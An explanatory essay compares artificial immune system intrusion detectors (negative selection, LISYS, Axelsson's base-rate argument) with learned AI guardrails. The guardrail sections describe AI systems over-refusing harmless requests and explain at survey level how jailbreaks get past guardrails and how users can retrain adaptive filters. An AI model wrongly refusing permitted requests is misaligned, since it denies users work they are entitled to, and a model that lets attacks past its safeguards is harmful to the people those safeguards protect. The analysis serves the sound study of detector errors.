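# What artificial immune system research predicts about adaptive AI guardrails and over-refusal

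## Intrusion detectors, AI guardrails and their two kinds of error

An artificial immune system (AIS) is a program whose method of learning or detection is modeled on the vertebrate immune system. From 1994, computer scientists built such programs as security tools. The usual design learned what was normal on a particular computer or network and raised an alarm at anything else. These detectors raised many alarms at harmless activity and scaled badly, and other methods largely displaced them. Some thirty years later, AI companies use learned filters to check what people ask language models and what the models answer. These filters can fail in the same two ways as the old detectors, by letting something harmful through or by stopping something harmless. Whether the older record predicts anything about the newer filters depends on how similar the two jobs are.

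### Signature detection and anomaly detection

An intrusion detection system is software that monitors events on a computer or network for signs that someone is breaking the rules on its use. The events might be network packets, log entries or the behaviour of running programs. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (Radack, 2007), a bulletin of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes this from an intrusion prevention system, which can also try to stop what it finds. The bulletin adds that many incidents are not malicious. For example, a user who mistypes an address may try to connect to a machine without authorization. An alarm would be accurate in the narrow sense that the user broke a rule, even though there was no attack.

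Intrusion detectors work in two basic ways. The first, signature detection (also called misuse detection), looks for attacks that somebody has already analysed. For example, an expert analyses a captured virus, picks a short sequence of bytes that appears in every copy but almost never in legitimate programs, and adds it to a list. A scanner then looks for any sequence on the list.

An anomaly detector builds a record of normal activity, usually by observing it for a while, and treats departures from that record as suspect. It can therefore catch an attack that nobody has seen before. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson gives this as one of the method's main attractions. He also notes that an attacker may be able to teach the system to treat his activities as normal. This weakness matters for any system that keeps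 learning.

The two methods tend to err in opposite directions. *Immune System Approaches to Intrusion Detection* (Kim, Bentley and colleagues, 2008) reports that signature systems generally raise very few false alarms, which is why most commercial products used them, but miss new or disguised attacks. Anomaly systems catch new attacks but raise many false alarms. The paper attributes these false alarms to changes in legitimate network use over time, because a profile of last year's normal activity will flag much of this year's normal activity.

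The contrast is a matter of degree, though. Axelsson points out that the designer of a signature can make it more general, so that it catches more variants of an attack but also raises more false alarms. Any detector that matches approximately has some form of this trade-off.

### The immunology behind the detectors

A vertebrate's immune system faces a problem similar to an anomaly detector's. It has to deal with microbes that neither the animal nor its ancestors ever met, while leaving the animal's own tissue alone. According to estimates given in *Computer Immunology* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 1997), there are as many as 10^16 patterns to detect, but only about 10^5 genes from which to build the immune system and the rest of the body. Later counts of human genes were well below that, so the gap is even wider. A genome that small cannot encode every detector separately.

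The body gets round the shortage with a partly random genetic process that gives each new lymphocyte its own kind of surface receptor. Lymphocytes are the white blood cells that recognize microbes. A receptor binds to anything that fits it closely enough, so a single cell can respond to several related microbes. But some random receptors also fit the body's own proteins. One class of lymphocytes, the T cells, matures in the thymus, a small organ in the upper chest, where the young cells meet a large sample of those proteins and die if they bind strongly to them. *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (Forrest, Perelson and colleagues, 1994) turned this culling into an algorithm called negative selection, which generates detectors at random and discards those that match normal data. AIS researchers also adopted the immunologists' terms, using "self" for the patterns a program has recorded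 as normal and "nonself" for all others.

Some self-reactive T cells survive the thymus, but the body has other ways to restrain them. Regulatory T cells, for example, monitor other immune cells and keep them from attacking the body's own tissue. According to Karolinska Institutet's *The 2025 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (2025), Shimon Sakaguchi made the first key discovery about regulatory T cells in 1995, when many researchers believed that deletion in the thymus fully explained tolerance. The designers of the first negative-selection detectors were therefore copying what many immunologists then thought was the complete safeguard.

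As a further check, a mature T cell that binds its target for the first time normally needs a second signal before it attacks. This signal, called costimulation, comes from a cell that has detected signs of infection or damage. Without it, the T cell usually becomes inactive or dies. The second signal matters for computing because a simple anomaly detector treats unfamiliarity itself as evidence of harm, while costimulation requires independent evidence.

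The immune system also improves with use. During a first infection, the lymphocytes that happen to fit the microbe multiply. B cells, one class of lymphocyte, mutate as they multiply, and the best-fitting descendants multiply most. *Principles of a Computer Immune System* (Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 1997) likens this to a genetic algorithm, a search method that varies candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. Some of the improved cells persist for years and can clear the same microbe, if it returns, before the animal shows symptoms. Vaccines work by creating this immune memory in advance.

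Two kinds of immune system failure are relevant to false alarms. In autoimmunity, the immune system attacks the body's own tissue, as in type 1 diabetes or lupus. In an allergy, it responds to something foreign but harmless, such as pollen or a peanut protein, and the response itself does the damage. An allergic reaction is therefore a correct detection if the system is judged only on telling self from nonself.

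### False alarms as autoimmunity

The comparison between a security program's false alarms and autoimmune disease is about as old as the field. *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers*, a 1994 paper by Jeffrey Kephart, described a system that he and his colleagues at IBM were building to analyse new viruses automatically. Kephart wrote that false positives in the body, where an immune cell accidentally reacts to the body's own tissue, cause autoimmune disease, and he treated false alarms by anti-virus software as the equivalent. Such false alarms had already led to at least one lawsuit, from a vendor whose legitimate program a scanner had flagged.

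Forrest's group at the University of New Mexico had made the same link by 1997. In April of that year, Somayaji and colleagues gave false alarms as their example of an "autoimmune response" in a computer, and suggested preventing them with a censoring step like the one in the thymus. In October, Forrest and colleagues cited autoimmune diseases as cases of the immune system "confusing self with other", to show how hard it is to tell the two apart even after a very long period of evolution.

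Kephart also saw a limit to the analogy. He argued that any defence has to distinguish the harmful from the benign. The body can solve the easier problem of distinguishing self from nonself instead, because its chemistry stays fairly stable through life and rejecting a harmless foreign thing seldom does it much harm. He allowed exceptions for blood transfusions and organ transplants, and allergy is another. Neither condition holds for computers. Their owners install new software all the time, and a false alarm can lead someone to erase a perfectly good program or give up on anti-virus software altogether. Kephart's design therefore required more than unfamiliarity to trigger a response, in effect a second signal. The system also looked for behaviour typical of viruses, and it set out decoy programs for a suspected virus to infect. A modified decoy was near-certain proof of a virus.

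His objection seems to apply at least as strongly to language models, because people constantly bring them new harmless requests and there is no fixed set of normal ones to memorize.

### Guardrails, trained refusal and over-refusal

A guardrail is a learned filter that screens what goes into an AI model, what comes out of it, or the actions it takes. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in security research), Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) examine guardrails against jailbreaks, which are prompts people craft to get a model past its safety training. In their account, the guardrail inspects the user's prompt, the model's internal state or the finished answer, and returns a verdict of allow or block. If the verdict is block, the user gets a stock apology instead of the answer. Some guardrails in the survey follow hand-written rules, some are statistical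 classifiers, and others use a second language model to reach the verdict.

Developers also train the model itself to refuse. The user may see much the same apology as when a separate classifier blocks the exchange, but here the model that would have answered writes the refusal. Its developer can change how often it refuses only indirectly, by retraining it or rewording its instructions. A separate classifier typically produces a score, and the system blocks anything that scores above a threshold the operator chooses. Moving that threshold trades one kind of error for the other without changing the underlying model.

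The distinction affects how errors add up. Wang and colleagues explain that a jailbreak works against both layers only if the guardrail allows the exchange and the model produces the harmful content. A harmless request also has to get through both layers to be answered. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests and the guardrail wrongly blocks 0.5%. Together they turn away between 1% and 1.5%, depending on how far their mistakes overlap. Adding the guardrail can only lower the number of successful attacks and raise the number of wrongful refusals. Forrest and colleagues made a related point in 1997, when they said they would rather tolerate misses than false alarms because another layer may catch what one layer misses. A later layer can't undo a false alarm once an earlier one has acted on it.

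Over-refusal occurs when any layer of the system refuses or blocks a harmless request. For example, someone might ask how to kill a frozen process on a Linux machine and get a lecture about violence. Researchers have measured over-refusal in language models since 2023, and some have likened it to autoimmunity. By the definitions above, allergy is at least as close a match, because the request comes from outside the system.

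Guardrails can also be static or adaptive. A static guardrail applies the same rules or the same trained classifier until its developer ships a new version, while an adaptive guardrail changes after deployment in response to new attacks or its own errors. (Wang and colleagues use "static" and "dynamic" mainly to distinguish guardrails that leave the user's input as it is from those that rewrite it to disarm an attack.) Adaptive guardrails most closely resemble immune learning and memory, but they also raise Axelsson's worry about attackers teaching the system. Somayaji and colleagues conceded that their own proposal had the same weakness, because a system that adjusts to changing user behaviour is open to "training" by malicious users.

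### Precision and the base rate

Two numbers describe how well a detector or guardrail separates harmful from harmless inputs. The detection rate is the share of harmful inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless ones. Testers can measure both by running the detector on a set of known attacks and a set of known harmless inputs, without knowing how common harmful inputs are.

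Neither number answers what someone looking at an alarm wants to know, which is how likely the alarm is to be real. That is precision, the share of flagged inputs that are harmful, and it depends on a third quantity, the base rate, the share of all inputs that are harmful. Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false positive rate. Bayes' rule gives

P(harmful | flagged) = P(flagged | harmful) × P(harmful) / P(flagged)

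Flagged inputs come from two places. A fraction *b* of all inputs is harmful, and the detector flags *d* of those. The remaining 1 − *b* is harmless, and the detector flags *f* of those. So P(flagged) = *bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*, and

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When harmful inputs are rare, *b* is tiny and 1 − *b* is nearly 1. The first term in the denominator shrinks with *b* and the second barely changes, so false alarms far outnumber true ones unless *f* is also tiny.

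A hypothetical guardrail screens 1,000,000 requests, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. It detects 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. Both rates would look good in most product announcements.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

Precision is 95 out of roughly 5,095, or about 1.9%, so the guardrail stops about 53 harmless requests for every harmful one. Raising the detection rate to 100% would lift precision only to about 2%, while cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.05%, would lift it to about 16%. For half of all blocks to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500, which is close to the base rate. In general, when harmful requests are rare, precision reaches one half when *f* is about equal to *b* ×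 *d*.

Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detection, first in a 1999 conference paper and then in a longer 2000 article. People's intuitions about such problems are poor. He gives the standard medical example, in which a test is 99% accurate and the disease affects 1 person in 10,000, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. He admits that this answer surprised him too. His computing example is a small site with a few dozen machines that logs 1,000,000 audit records a day. He supposes two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so *b* is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and he wrote that by then "no one will care less when the alarm goes off".

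Much of the argument depends on that last remark about people. Axelsson had no experiments on security staff to draw on, so he used studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These seemed to indicate that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half its alerts are false. A security officer who has stopped trusting the alarm ignores true alerts along with false ones, which lowers the detection rate in practice.

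When a guardrail blocks automatically, there is no human reviewer to tire of false alarms, and low precision harms users directly. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, someone who sends 200 harmless requests should expect about one wrongful block, and has roughly a 63% chance of at least one if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, since a nurse asking about overdoses will be wrongly blocked far more often than someone looking for recipes. Whether stopping 95 harmful requests justifies 5,000 wrongful blocks depends on what those requests would have led to, which precision doesn't measure. If a guardrail sends its flags to human reviewers instead, Axelsson's argument applies more or less unchanged.

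He acknowledged that his base-rate figures were guesses, and they depend on what counts as a single event. An intruder who uses a stolen account for a week leaves far more than ten records, which gives a detector more chances to catch the intrusion. The unit also matters for guardrails, because the base rate per request can be very different from the rate per conversation or per user.

Axelsson also compared his requirement with the few published test results he could find. All the results he classed as anomaly detection had false positive rates at least ten times too high, though they came from just two detectors in a single 1993 study. Some other systems came close to meeting the requirement, including the best signature detector in a large trial for DARPA, the US defence research agency. In that trial, detection rates fell sharply on attacks the systems had not seen before, but false alarms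 did not rise to match. Axelsson suspected that this made the detectors look better than they were. The testers had changed the attacks between training and testing but kept the same kind of harmless background traffic, so they never tested the systems on harmless activity that was new to them. The same doubt applies to any guardrail whose false positive rate is measured on harmless requests much like the ones it trained on.

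## 1994 to 1997: detectors built to ignore normal data

The first negative-selection program guarded files that should never change, so it did not have to cope with new harmless activity. Forrest and colleagues presented it in 1994 as a change detector, a program that records what some data look like and raises an alarm if they later differ. Checksum programs already did this by storing a short number computed from each file and computing it again later. Forrest and colleagues wanted a method that could put a different set of detectors on every machine. A virus missed by one machine would then probably be detected by the next, so it was acceptable for each machine to miss some changes.

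### Generating detectors and monitoring with them

The algorithm cuts the protected data into strings of equal length, which together make up self. It then generates random strings of the same length, compares each one with every self string, discards any that match, and keeps the rest as detectors. From then on, it repeatedly compares the protected data with the detectors. No detector matched the original data, so a match means the data has changed.

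The paper's first example protects 32 bits of data, cut into eight strings of four:

0010 1000 1001 0000 0100 0010 1001 0011

Suppose that the random candidates are 0111, 1000, 0101 and 1001, and that two strings match only if they are identical. The candidates 1000 and 1001 appear in the data, so the algorithm discards them and keeps 0111 and 0101 as detectors. If a virus then flips the second bit of the last string, turning 0011 into 0111, the detector 0111 matches it and the program reports a change.

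The two detectors catch only two of the ten possible nonself strings, though, since the data contain six of the sixteen possible four-bit strings. If the virus had flipped the first bit instead, producing 1011, the program would have missed it. It would also miss any deletion, since the remaining strings would all still be self.

A program can detect abnormal data by storing the self strings and raising an alarm at any string not on the list, or by storing samples of everything else and raising an alarm at any match. Esponda, Forrest and Helman (2004) showed in *A Formal Framework for Positive and Negative Detection Schemes* that, with a suitable matching rule, the two approaches accept exactly the same strings. The practical advantage of negative detectors is that each one can work alone. One match is enough for an alarm, so a machine can hold a few detectors and never consult other machines.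 A machine with only part of the list of self strings would have to consult them, because a string missing from its part might be on another machine's.

### Partial matching

Under exact matching, every nonself string needs its own detector, and there are about 4.3 billion possible 32-bit strings. Forrest and colleagues therefore used a looser rule from theoretical immunology, called r-contiguous matching. Two strings of the same length match if they agree in at least *r* adjacent positions. For example, ABADCBAB and CAGDCBBA agree on the letters DCB in positions four to six, so they match if *r* is 3 or less. The rule is a rough model of how one immune receptor binds to several similar molecules, but they chose it fairly arbitrarily, mainly because it made the mathematics easy.

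The probability that two random strings match, *P_M*, depends on *r*, the string length *l* and the number of symbols in the alphabet, *m*. A run of *r* agreements that starts at the first position has probability *m*^−*r*. A run can also start at any of the next *l* − *r* positions. To avoid counting a long run several times, the formula counts a later start only if it follows a disagreement, which has probability (*m* − 1)/*m*. Adding these together gives

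*P_M* ≈ *m*^−*r* × [(*l* − *r*)(*m* − 1)/*m* + 1]

For 32-bit strings and *r* = 8, this is 13/256, or about 0.051. The exact value is slightly lower, 0.0502, because the sum counts a pair of strings twice if they agree in two separate runs. One detector therefore covers about 5% of all possible strings.

### The number of detectors and the number of candidates

A random string escapes one detector with probability 1 − *P_M*. If the detectors are independent, it escapes all *N_R* of them with probability

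*P_f* = (1 − *P_M*)^*N_R* ≈ e^(−*P_M* × *N_R*)

Solving for the number of detectors gives

*N_R* ≈ −ln *P_f* / *P_M*

To miss only 10% of random changes, the program needs 2.303/0.0502, or about 46 detectors. This formula doesn't include the amount of protected data, so in theory the same number of detectors could protect eight strings or eight million. Forrest and colleagues concluded that the method could protect very large data sets efficiently.

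The trouble lies in finding those 46. A candidate survives only if it fails to match every one of the *N_S* self strings, which has probability (1 − *P_M*)^*N_S*. The number of candidates the program has to generate is therefore

*N_R0* = −ln *P_f* / (*P_M* × (1 − *P_M*)^*N_S*)

The number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the number of self strings. At these settings, each extra self string eliminates about 5% of the candidates that would otherwise have survived, so the survival rate halves with every 13 or 14 strings. With 128 self strings, about 1 candidate in 730 survives. With 256, about 1 in 530,000 survives, and finding 46 detectors takes roughly 24 million candidates. By comparison, cutting the miss rate from 10% to 1% only doubles the number of candidates needed.

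Immunologists use the same equation for T cells. In *Theories and Quantification of Thymic Selection*, the equation implies that the number of T cells an animal must make before selection depends mostly on how varied its own proteins are, and only weakly on how reliably it needs to detect microbes.

Forrest and colleagues noted that the exponential growth disappears if *P_M* stays close to 1/*N_S*. About 37% of candidates then survive, however large self is. For 128 self strings, the formulas give roughly 800 candidates. But each detector covers less, so the program needs about 295 detectors instead of 46, and that number grows with the data. Someone would also have to choose a new matching rule whenever the data grew, which the group hoped to avoid.

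### The 1994 experiments

To check the formulas, Forrest and colleagues ran 1,000 trials at each of 16 sizes of self. In each trial they created random 32-bit self strings, generated candidate detectors until 46 had survived, replaced one self string with a random string, and recorded whether any detector matched the new string. The formula predicted a detection rate of 90.6% at every size.

| Self strings | Candidates predicted | Candidates needed (average) | Changes caught |
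|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 69 | 69 | 91.5% |
| 32 | 239 | 240 | 90.1% |
| 64 | 1,243 | 1,253 | 87.6% |
| 96 | 6,458 | 6,618 | 87.0% |
| 128 | 33,561 | 34,915 | 84.3% |

The predicted amount of computation was about right, and it was already high for a self of 128 32-bit strings, which is only 512 bytes of data. But the detection rate fell below the prediction as self grew. *An Immunological Approach to Change Detection* (D'haeseleer, Forrest and Helman, 1996) attributes this to the formula treating detectors as independent. A larger self leaves fewer strings that can serve as detectors, so the detectors overlap more and together cover less than the formula assumes.

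These trials measured only misses. False alarms were impossible because the program had compared every detector with all of self before the test began.

The method did better on real software. In one test, a simple virus called Timid infected more.com, a small program supplied with the DOS operating system. The program file contained 655 self strings, and Forrest and colleagues set *r* to 9. Two detectors caught the infection 73% of the time, and ten caught it in essentially every trial. The formula predicted that finding ten detectors would take about 100 million candidates, but it took about 7,300 on average. Forrest and colleagues thought this was most likely because real programs are far from random. Detection was easy because the virus added about 76 new strings to the file, and the detectors needed to match only one of them. Small changes were harder to detect. When the researchers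 altered a single instruction in a different compiled program, 50 detectors caught the change 38% of the time and 100 caught it 76% of the time.

### Cheaper ways to get the same result

Nearly all the work in generate-and-test goes into candidates that fail. D'haeseleer and colleagues described an algorithm that avoids guessing by building a table with a row for each possible *r*-bit pattern and a column for each position where the pattern could sit in a string. Each cell holds the number of ways to complete the string to the right of that pattern without matching self.

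The algorithm fills in the table from the right. In each column, a pattern that occurs in self at that position gets a zero. In the last column, the remaining patterns each get a one. In earlier columns, each remaining pattern's count is the sum of the counts for the two patterns that could come next, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. The first column then shows how many valid detectors start with each pattern, so the program can number the valid detectors and pick from them at random. For example, if self is 110100 and 100101 and *r* is 3, 32 of the 64 six-bit strings are valid detectors.

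The running time grows linearly with the amount of self instead of exponentially. But the table has 2^*r* rows, so large values of *r* still need a lot of time and memory. D'haeseleer and colleagues used the algorithm on a 3.2-megabyte copy of the text editor Emacs, which yielded about a million self strings. Between 30,000 and 120,000 detectors, depending on *r*, were enough to catch about half of random nonself strings.

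Elberfeld and Textor (2011), in *Negative selection algorithms on strings with efficient training and linear-time classification*, showed how to replace the detectors with an automaton built directly from the self strings. This simple machine reads a new string once and classifies it as negative selection would, so the same classification is possible without the exponential computation of the original procedure. Textor (2012), in *A comparative study of negative selection based anomaly detection in sequence data*, tested these faster methods on 14 real-world data sets. Negative selection did slightly better on average than the rival techniques, which suggests that its poor early reputation was partly due to slow implementations.

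### Holes

Faster algorithms can't remove holes, the nonself strings that no permitted detector can match. Suppose self consists of two three-bit strings, 010 and 111, and *r* is 2. A detector for the nonself string 110 would have to share either its first two bits or its last two:

- A detector that starts with 11 also matches the self string 111.
- A detector that ends with 10 also matches the self string 010.

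The algorithm has to discard both kinds, so it can never detect 110. It can't detect 011 for the same reason, but it can detect the other four nonself strings, 000, 001, 100 and 101. Each hole begins like one self string and ends like the other.

Holes can take up a large part of the space. Another example in the 1994 paper has four self strings, 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000, again with *r* = 2. Checking all sixteen possible detectors shows that only 1101 is valid. It catches eight of the twelve nonself strings, and the other four are holes.

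Exact matching has no holes, because a detector identical to a nonself string matches nothing else. Partial matching can create holes because each detector also matches other strings, some of which may be self. D'haeseleer, Forrest and Helman (1997) proved this for a general class of matching rules in *A Distributed Approach to Anomaly Detection*. They took an arbitrary string, listed every detector that matches it, and for each detector added to self a different string that it also matches. The algorithm must then discard every detector on the list, so the original string is a hole. The construction works for any practical rule under which every detector matches the same number of strings. It doesn't prove that every collection of normal data has holes, but under r-contiguous matching two self strings can be enough to create one.

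The designer can reduce the number of holes by increasing *r*, but this requires more detectors. D'haeseleer and colleagues counted the holes and detectors for 250 random self strings of 32 bits, placing the detectors as far apart as they could.

| *r* | Share of strings one detector matches | Detectors needed to catch 90% | Holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.56% | 313 | 2,649 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 153 | 24,911 |
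| 9 | 2.4% | 76 | about 2.2 million |
| 8 | 5.1% | impossible | about 518 million |

In the last row, which has the same string length and *r* as the 1994 trials, about 12% of all possible strings are holes, so no number of detectors could reach a 90% detection rate.

Holes also weaken the case for spreading detectors over many machines. Forrest and colleagues calculated that if each machine independently misses 10% of changes, five machines together miss only 1 in 100,000. But machines that protect the same data with the same matching rule all have the same holes, so an attack that falls into one gets past every machine. Forrest and colleagues had already recognized that someone might build a virus entirely out of strings found in the protected program. They thought this would be very difficult in practice, and suggested cutting the data into strings of a different length on each machine.

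D'haeseleer and colleagues suggested giving each machine a different matching rule, for instance by rearranging the bits before comparing them. In the three-bit example, swapping the second and third bits turns the self strings into 001 and 111 and the holes into 101 and 011. The detectors 100 and 010 are now valid, and together they catch all six nonself strings.

Rearranging longer strings removes only some of the holes. Esponda and colleagues constructed cases in which a hole remains after every possible rearrangement. Stibor, Timmis and Eckert objected that random rearrangement also destroys the meaning of the data. It scatters normal strings that had been close together and creates holes where no normal data should be.

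The immune system has holes too. *Degenerate T-cell Recognition of Peptides on MHC Molecules Creates Large Holes* (Calis, de Boer and Keşmir, 2012) compared human protein fragments with fragments from 174 species of bacteria and 1,000 sets of viral proteins. Only about 0.2% of the foreign fragments were identical to a human one, but because T cells need only a partial match, the paper estimated that they cannot distinguish about a third of the foreign fragments from the body's own.

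D'haeseleer and colleagues pointed out that holes lie close to self and so give the detector some tolerance of small variations. A hole may prevent a false alarm when a normal program does something slightly new. The same hole may hide a virus whose machine code is much like the code around it, and the matching rule cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Two assumptions about normal data

The 1994 design depends on a complete and lasting record of self. Forrest and colleagues said the method seemed best suited to strings that do not change over time, and that the data had to be uncorrupted when the program generated its detectors. Three years later, D'haeseleer and colleagues still described the method, like most anomaly detectors, as relying on "an accurate and stable description of self".

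The formulas imply false alarms when the record of self is incomplete. *P_f* is the chance of missing a random string that was absent from self when the program made its detectors, whether or not the string is harmful. If 46 detectors catch 90.6% of random malicious strings, they will also flag 90.6% of random harmless strings that happen to be new. Because the detection rate and the false positive rate are equal among new strings, Bayes' rule implies that the precision equals the base rate. An operator could conclude from an alarm that a string was new, but not whether it was harmful.

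Real harmless activity isn't random. If it resembles past activity more than attacks do, the detector will flag it less often. Wortel, Keşmir and colleagues (2020) studied how far this can help in *Is T Cell Negative Selection a Learning Algorithm?* This matters in immunology because a T cell in the thymus encounters at most about a tenth of the body's own protein fragments. They simulated negative selection on six-letter strings of text, deleting every detector that reacted to any string in a sample of fewer than 1,000 English strings. The remaining detectors reacted more to Xhosa, a South African language, than to English strings outside that sample.

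Negative selection can generalize from a sample, but Wortel and colleagues found that it does so only under two conditions. First, matching has to be moderately loose. When a detector needed all six letters to match, deletion did nothing to prevent matches with unseen English, and when one letter was enough, deletion often removed every detector. Second, the two classes have to differ in ways that the matching rule can pick up. English was easy to distinguish from Xhosa, but human protein fragments were much harder to distinguish from HIV fragments, because most HIV fragments resembled human ones more than they resembled each other. Choosing a less repetitive sample of human fragments improved the result considerably. The second condition is hard for any language filter to meet, since a harmful request and a harmless one can share most of their words.

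The design's other assumption is that anything unfamiliar deserves an alarm. In one of the 1994 tests, Forrest and colleagues added a short loop to a program's source code and recompiled it, and two detectors flagged the change 74% of the time. They counted this as a success, since the loop stood in for an infection. But programmers add loops and recompile all the time, and the detectors would have reacted the same way to a legitimate update. That is the right behaviour for a file that nobody should change, but in software under active development it produces false alarms, and the owner has to generate new detectors after every update.

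Esponda and colleagues later stated the assumption in terms of probability. They modelled an attacker as equally likely to produce any string, which they considered a conservative choice when little is known about future attacks. Under that model, the most suspicious string is the one that normal activity is least likely to produce. They reported that this had been enough for some problems in their earlier experiments, but that others had needed a specific model of malicious behaviour. Negative selection has neither such a model nor an equivalent of the second signal that Kephart built into his virus detector the same year.

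By 1997 the New Mexico group was moving from files to patterns of activity. The group had some reason for optimism, because the sequences of requests that certain programs make to the operating system had proved quite stable. Network traffic changes more, and when Steven Hofmeyr adapted negative selection for LISYS, a system that monitored a live network, LISYS had to select new detectors using traffic as it arrived.

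## 1997 to 2002: working prototypes and their false alarms

In *Architecture for an Artificial Immune System*, Hofmeyr and Forrest added several mechanisms to negative selection to help LISYS cope with changing traffic. Most were meant to reduce false alarms. The New Mexico group also developed a detector for the programs running on a single computer, which led to pH, a system that slowed suspicious programs down without asking anyone. The LISYS results come from simulations based on recorded traffic, but people ran pH on working machines for weeks, so the pH results give a better idea of the problems false alarms cause.

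### How LISYS worked

Hofmeyr and Forrest designed LISYS for a broadcast network, on which every computer receives every packet. It examined only the packets that open a TCP connection, the usual kind of connection for email, web pages and remote logins. From each of these it took the addresses of the two computers and the service requested. Hofmeyr (1999), in *An Immunological Model of Distributed Detection and Its Application to Computer Security*, explains how this information fits into 49 bits:

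- 8 bits identify a computer on the local network.
- 32 bits hold the full address of the other computer.
- 1 bit records which of the two is the server.
- 8 bits give the type of service.

Self was the set of strings that normally occurred on the network, so a first connection between two computers was likely to count as nonself, whatever its purpose.

Each computer held 100 detectors. Matching was r-contiguous with *r* = 12, so each detector covered about 0.5% of all possible strings. Each detector went through the following stages:

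1. LISYS generates a random string and compares it with passing traffic for four days, the tolerization period. A single match is enough for LISYS to delete the string and start again with a new one.
2. A string that survives becomes a mature detector and starts counting its matches. It raises an alarm when the count reaches an activation threshold of 10. The count also falls by about one a day, so the matches have to come fairly close together.
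3. The alarm goes to a human operator, who has one day to confirm it. The confirmation is the second signal. If none arrives, LISYS treats the alarm as false and deletes the detector.
4. Confirmed detectors compete to become memory detectors, and those that match the offending string most closely win. A memory detector needs only one match to raise an alarm, and it has no fixed lifespan.
5. LISYS deletes other mature detectors at random, after 14 days on average, and replaces them with new strings.

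Unlike the 1994 program, LISYS never assembled a complete record of self. Each detector learned only from the traffic that passed during its own four days of training, so an attack in progress would mislead only the detectors in training at the time. The constant replacement of detectors let LISYS adjust when normal traffic changed, but it also meant that some detectors were always out of service. With four days of training and about 14 of use, a detector spends 22% of its time in training, and in the simulations about 23% of detectors were immature at any moment.

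To improve detection, LISYS also temporarily lowered the threshold for every detector on a computer when one of them got its first match. This helped against attacks from many places at once. Each computer scrambled the 49 bits in its own way so that the computers would not all share the same holes.

The second signal was convenient for the operator, who could deal with a false alarm by ignoring it. But LISYS handled an alarm the operator had never read the same way as one the operator had judged false. If the operator stopped reading the alarms, as Axelsson feared, LISYS would also delete the detectors that had found real attacks.

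### The first test

Hofmeyr and Forrest recorded 2.3 million connections over 50 days on a network of 50 computers in their university department. They removed about a third, leaving 1.5 million connections made up of only 3,900 different strings. They also had records of seven real incidents on the network. Most were probes, in which someone tries many computers or services to find a weak one, but in at least one the intruder got into a computer.

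Fifty days of traffic was too little for long experiments, so Hofmeyr and Forrest simulated more by drawing strings at random from the recorded traffic, in proportion to how often each had occurred. A simulated day had 25,000 connections. They ran LISYS on 30 days of normal traffic and then on the seven incidents, with a day of normal traffic between incidents. Over 30 runs, it detected all seven incidents and raised an average of 1.76 false alarms a day. They noted that people in the field regarded anything below ten a day as very low.

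That is one false alarm for roughly every 14,000 connections, but attacks were also rare. The seven incidents came from the same 50 days of recording, and at 1.76 false alarms a day, LISYS would raise 88 over that period. If each incident counts as one alarm, about 1 alarm in 14 is real. An operator could probably pick out real attacks more easily than this ratio suggests, because LISYS flagged at least 44% of the nonself strings in every incident, so a real attack would usually show up as a burst of alarms.

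Hofmeyr and Forrest also varied the mechanisms to find out what each one contributed.

| Mechanism | Effect |
|---|---|
| Activation threshold | Cut false alarms by nearly its own value, for thresholds up to 10 |
| Second signal | Cut false alarms by a factor of 3 |
| Tolerization period | Shortening it from 4 days to half a day raised false alarms from 1.7 to 15 a day |
| Memory detectors | Raised detection of repeated patterns from 25% to 75% |
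| Different representation on each computer | Up to 3 times better detection of nonself strings that resembled self |
| Temporarily lowered thresholds | Up to 10 times better detection of a simulated attack from many places |

The memory test gave LISYS 1,000 random connections between internal computers, then the same 1,000 again 20 days later. The improvement disappeared if ordinary detectors never expired, so replacing old detectors mattered here too.

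The activation threshold did the most to reduce false alarms, and it hardly affected detection of these seven incidents, each of which contained dozens of nonself strings. Hofmeyr and Forrest pointed out that attackers can evade it by spreading their connections out so that the count never builds up, or by finishing the attack in fewer connections than the threshold requires.

### What the filtering and simulation removed

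The connections that Hofmeyr removed before the test were mostly the hardest to predict. Web and FTP servers accept connections from new computers all the time, so they have no stable set of normal partners. Computers that dial in through an internet provider may have a different address each time. An administrator used one machine to scan the others at irregular intervals, which was legitimate but looked like an attack. Hofmeyr said the filtering was meant to minimize acceptable new connections, and so false alarms. The filtering also meant that LISYS would miss any attack on the web and FTP services.

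The simulated traffic made the test even easier. Every normal string came from the same list of 3,900, and each string's frequency stayed constant from the first day to the last, which made the process stationary. No harmless connection could be new, so a false alarm could arise only from a string on the list that was too rare to have appeared while a detector was in training.

It's possible to work out how rare. If a string makes up a share *p* of all connections, the chance that it is absent from *t* connections in a row is

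(1 − *p*)^*t* ≈ e^(−*pt*)

Four days of traffic contains 100,000 connections. A string that occurs once a day on average has about a 2% chance of being absent for that long, while a string that occurs once a month has about an 88% chance. If the distribution of traffic stayed the same, LISYS could therefore get rid of almost all its false alarms by training for longer. But people on a real network buy new computers and contact new organizations, and training on more past traffic doesn't cover those changes.

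Drawing the strings at random also spread occurrences of each normal string evenly over time, while the attacks kept their original timing. The activation threshold separates bursts from scattered events, so the simulation favoured this threshold, which had done the most to reduce false alarms.

### Later tests on real traffic

In *Revisiting LISYS* (2002), Balthrop, Forrest and Glickman tested a simplified version on a network of six computers behind a firewall. To study the basic parts, they left out the second signal, the memory detectors and the different representations. Two weeks of real use produced 22,329 opening packets. As in the first test, false alarms fell as the tolerization period grew, and a threshold of 10 worked well.

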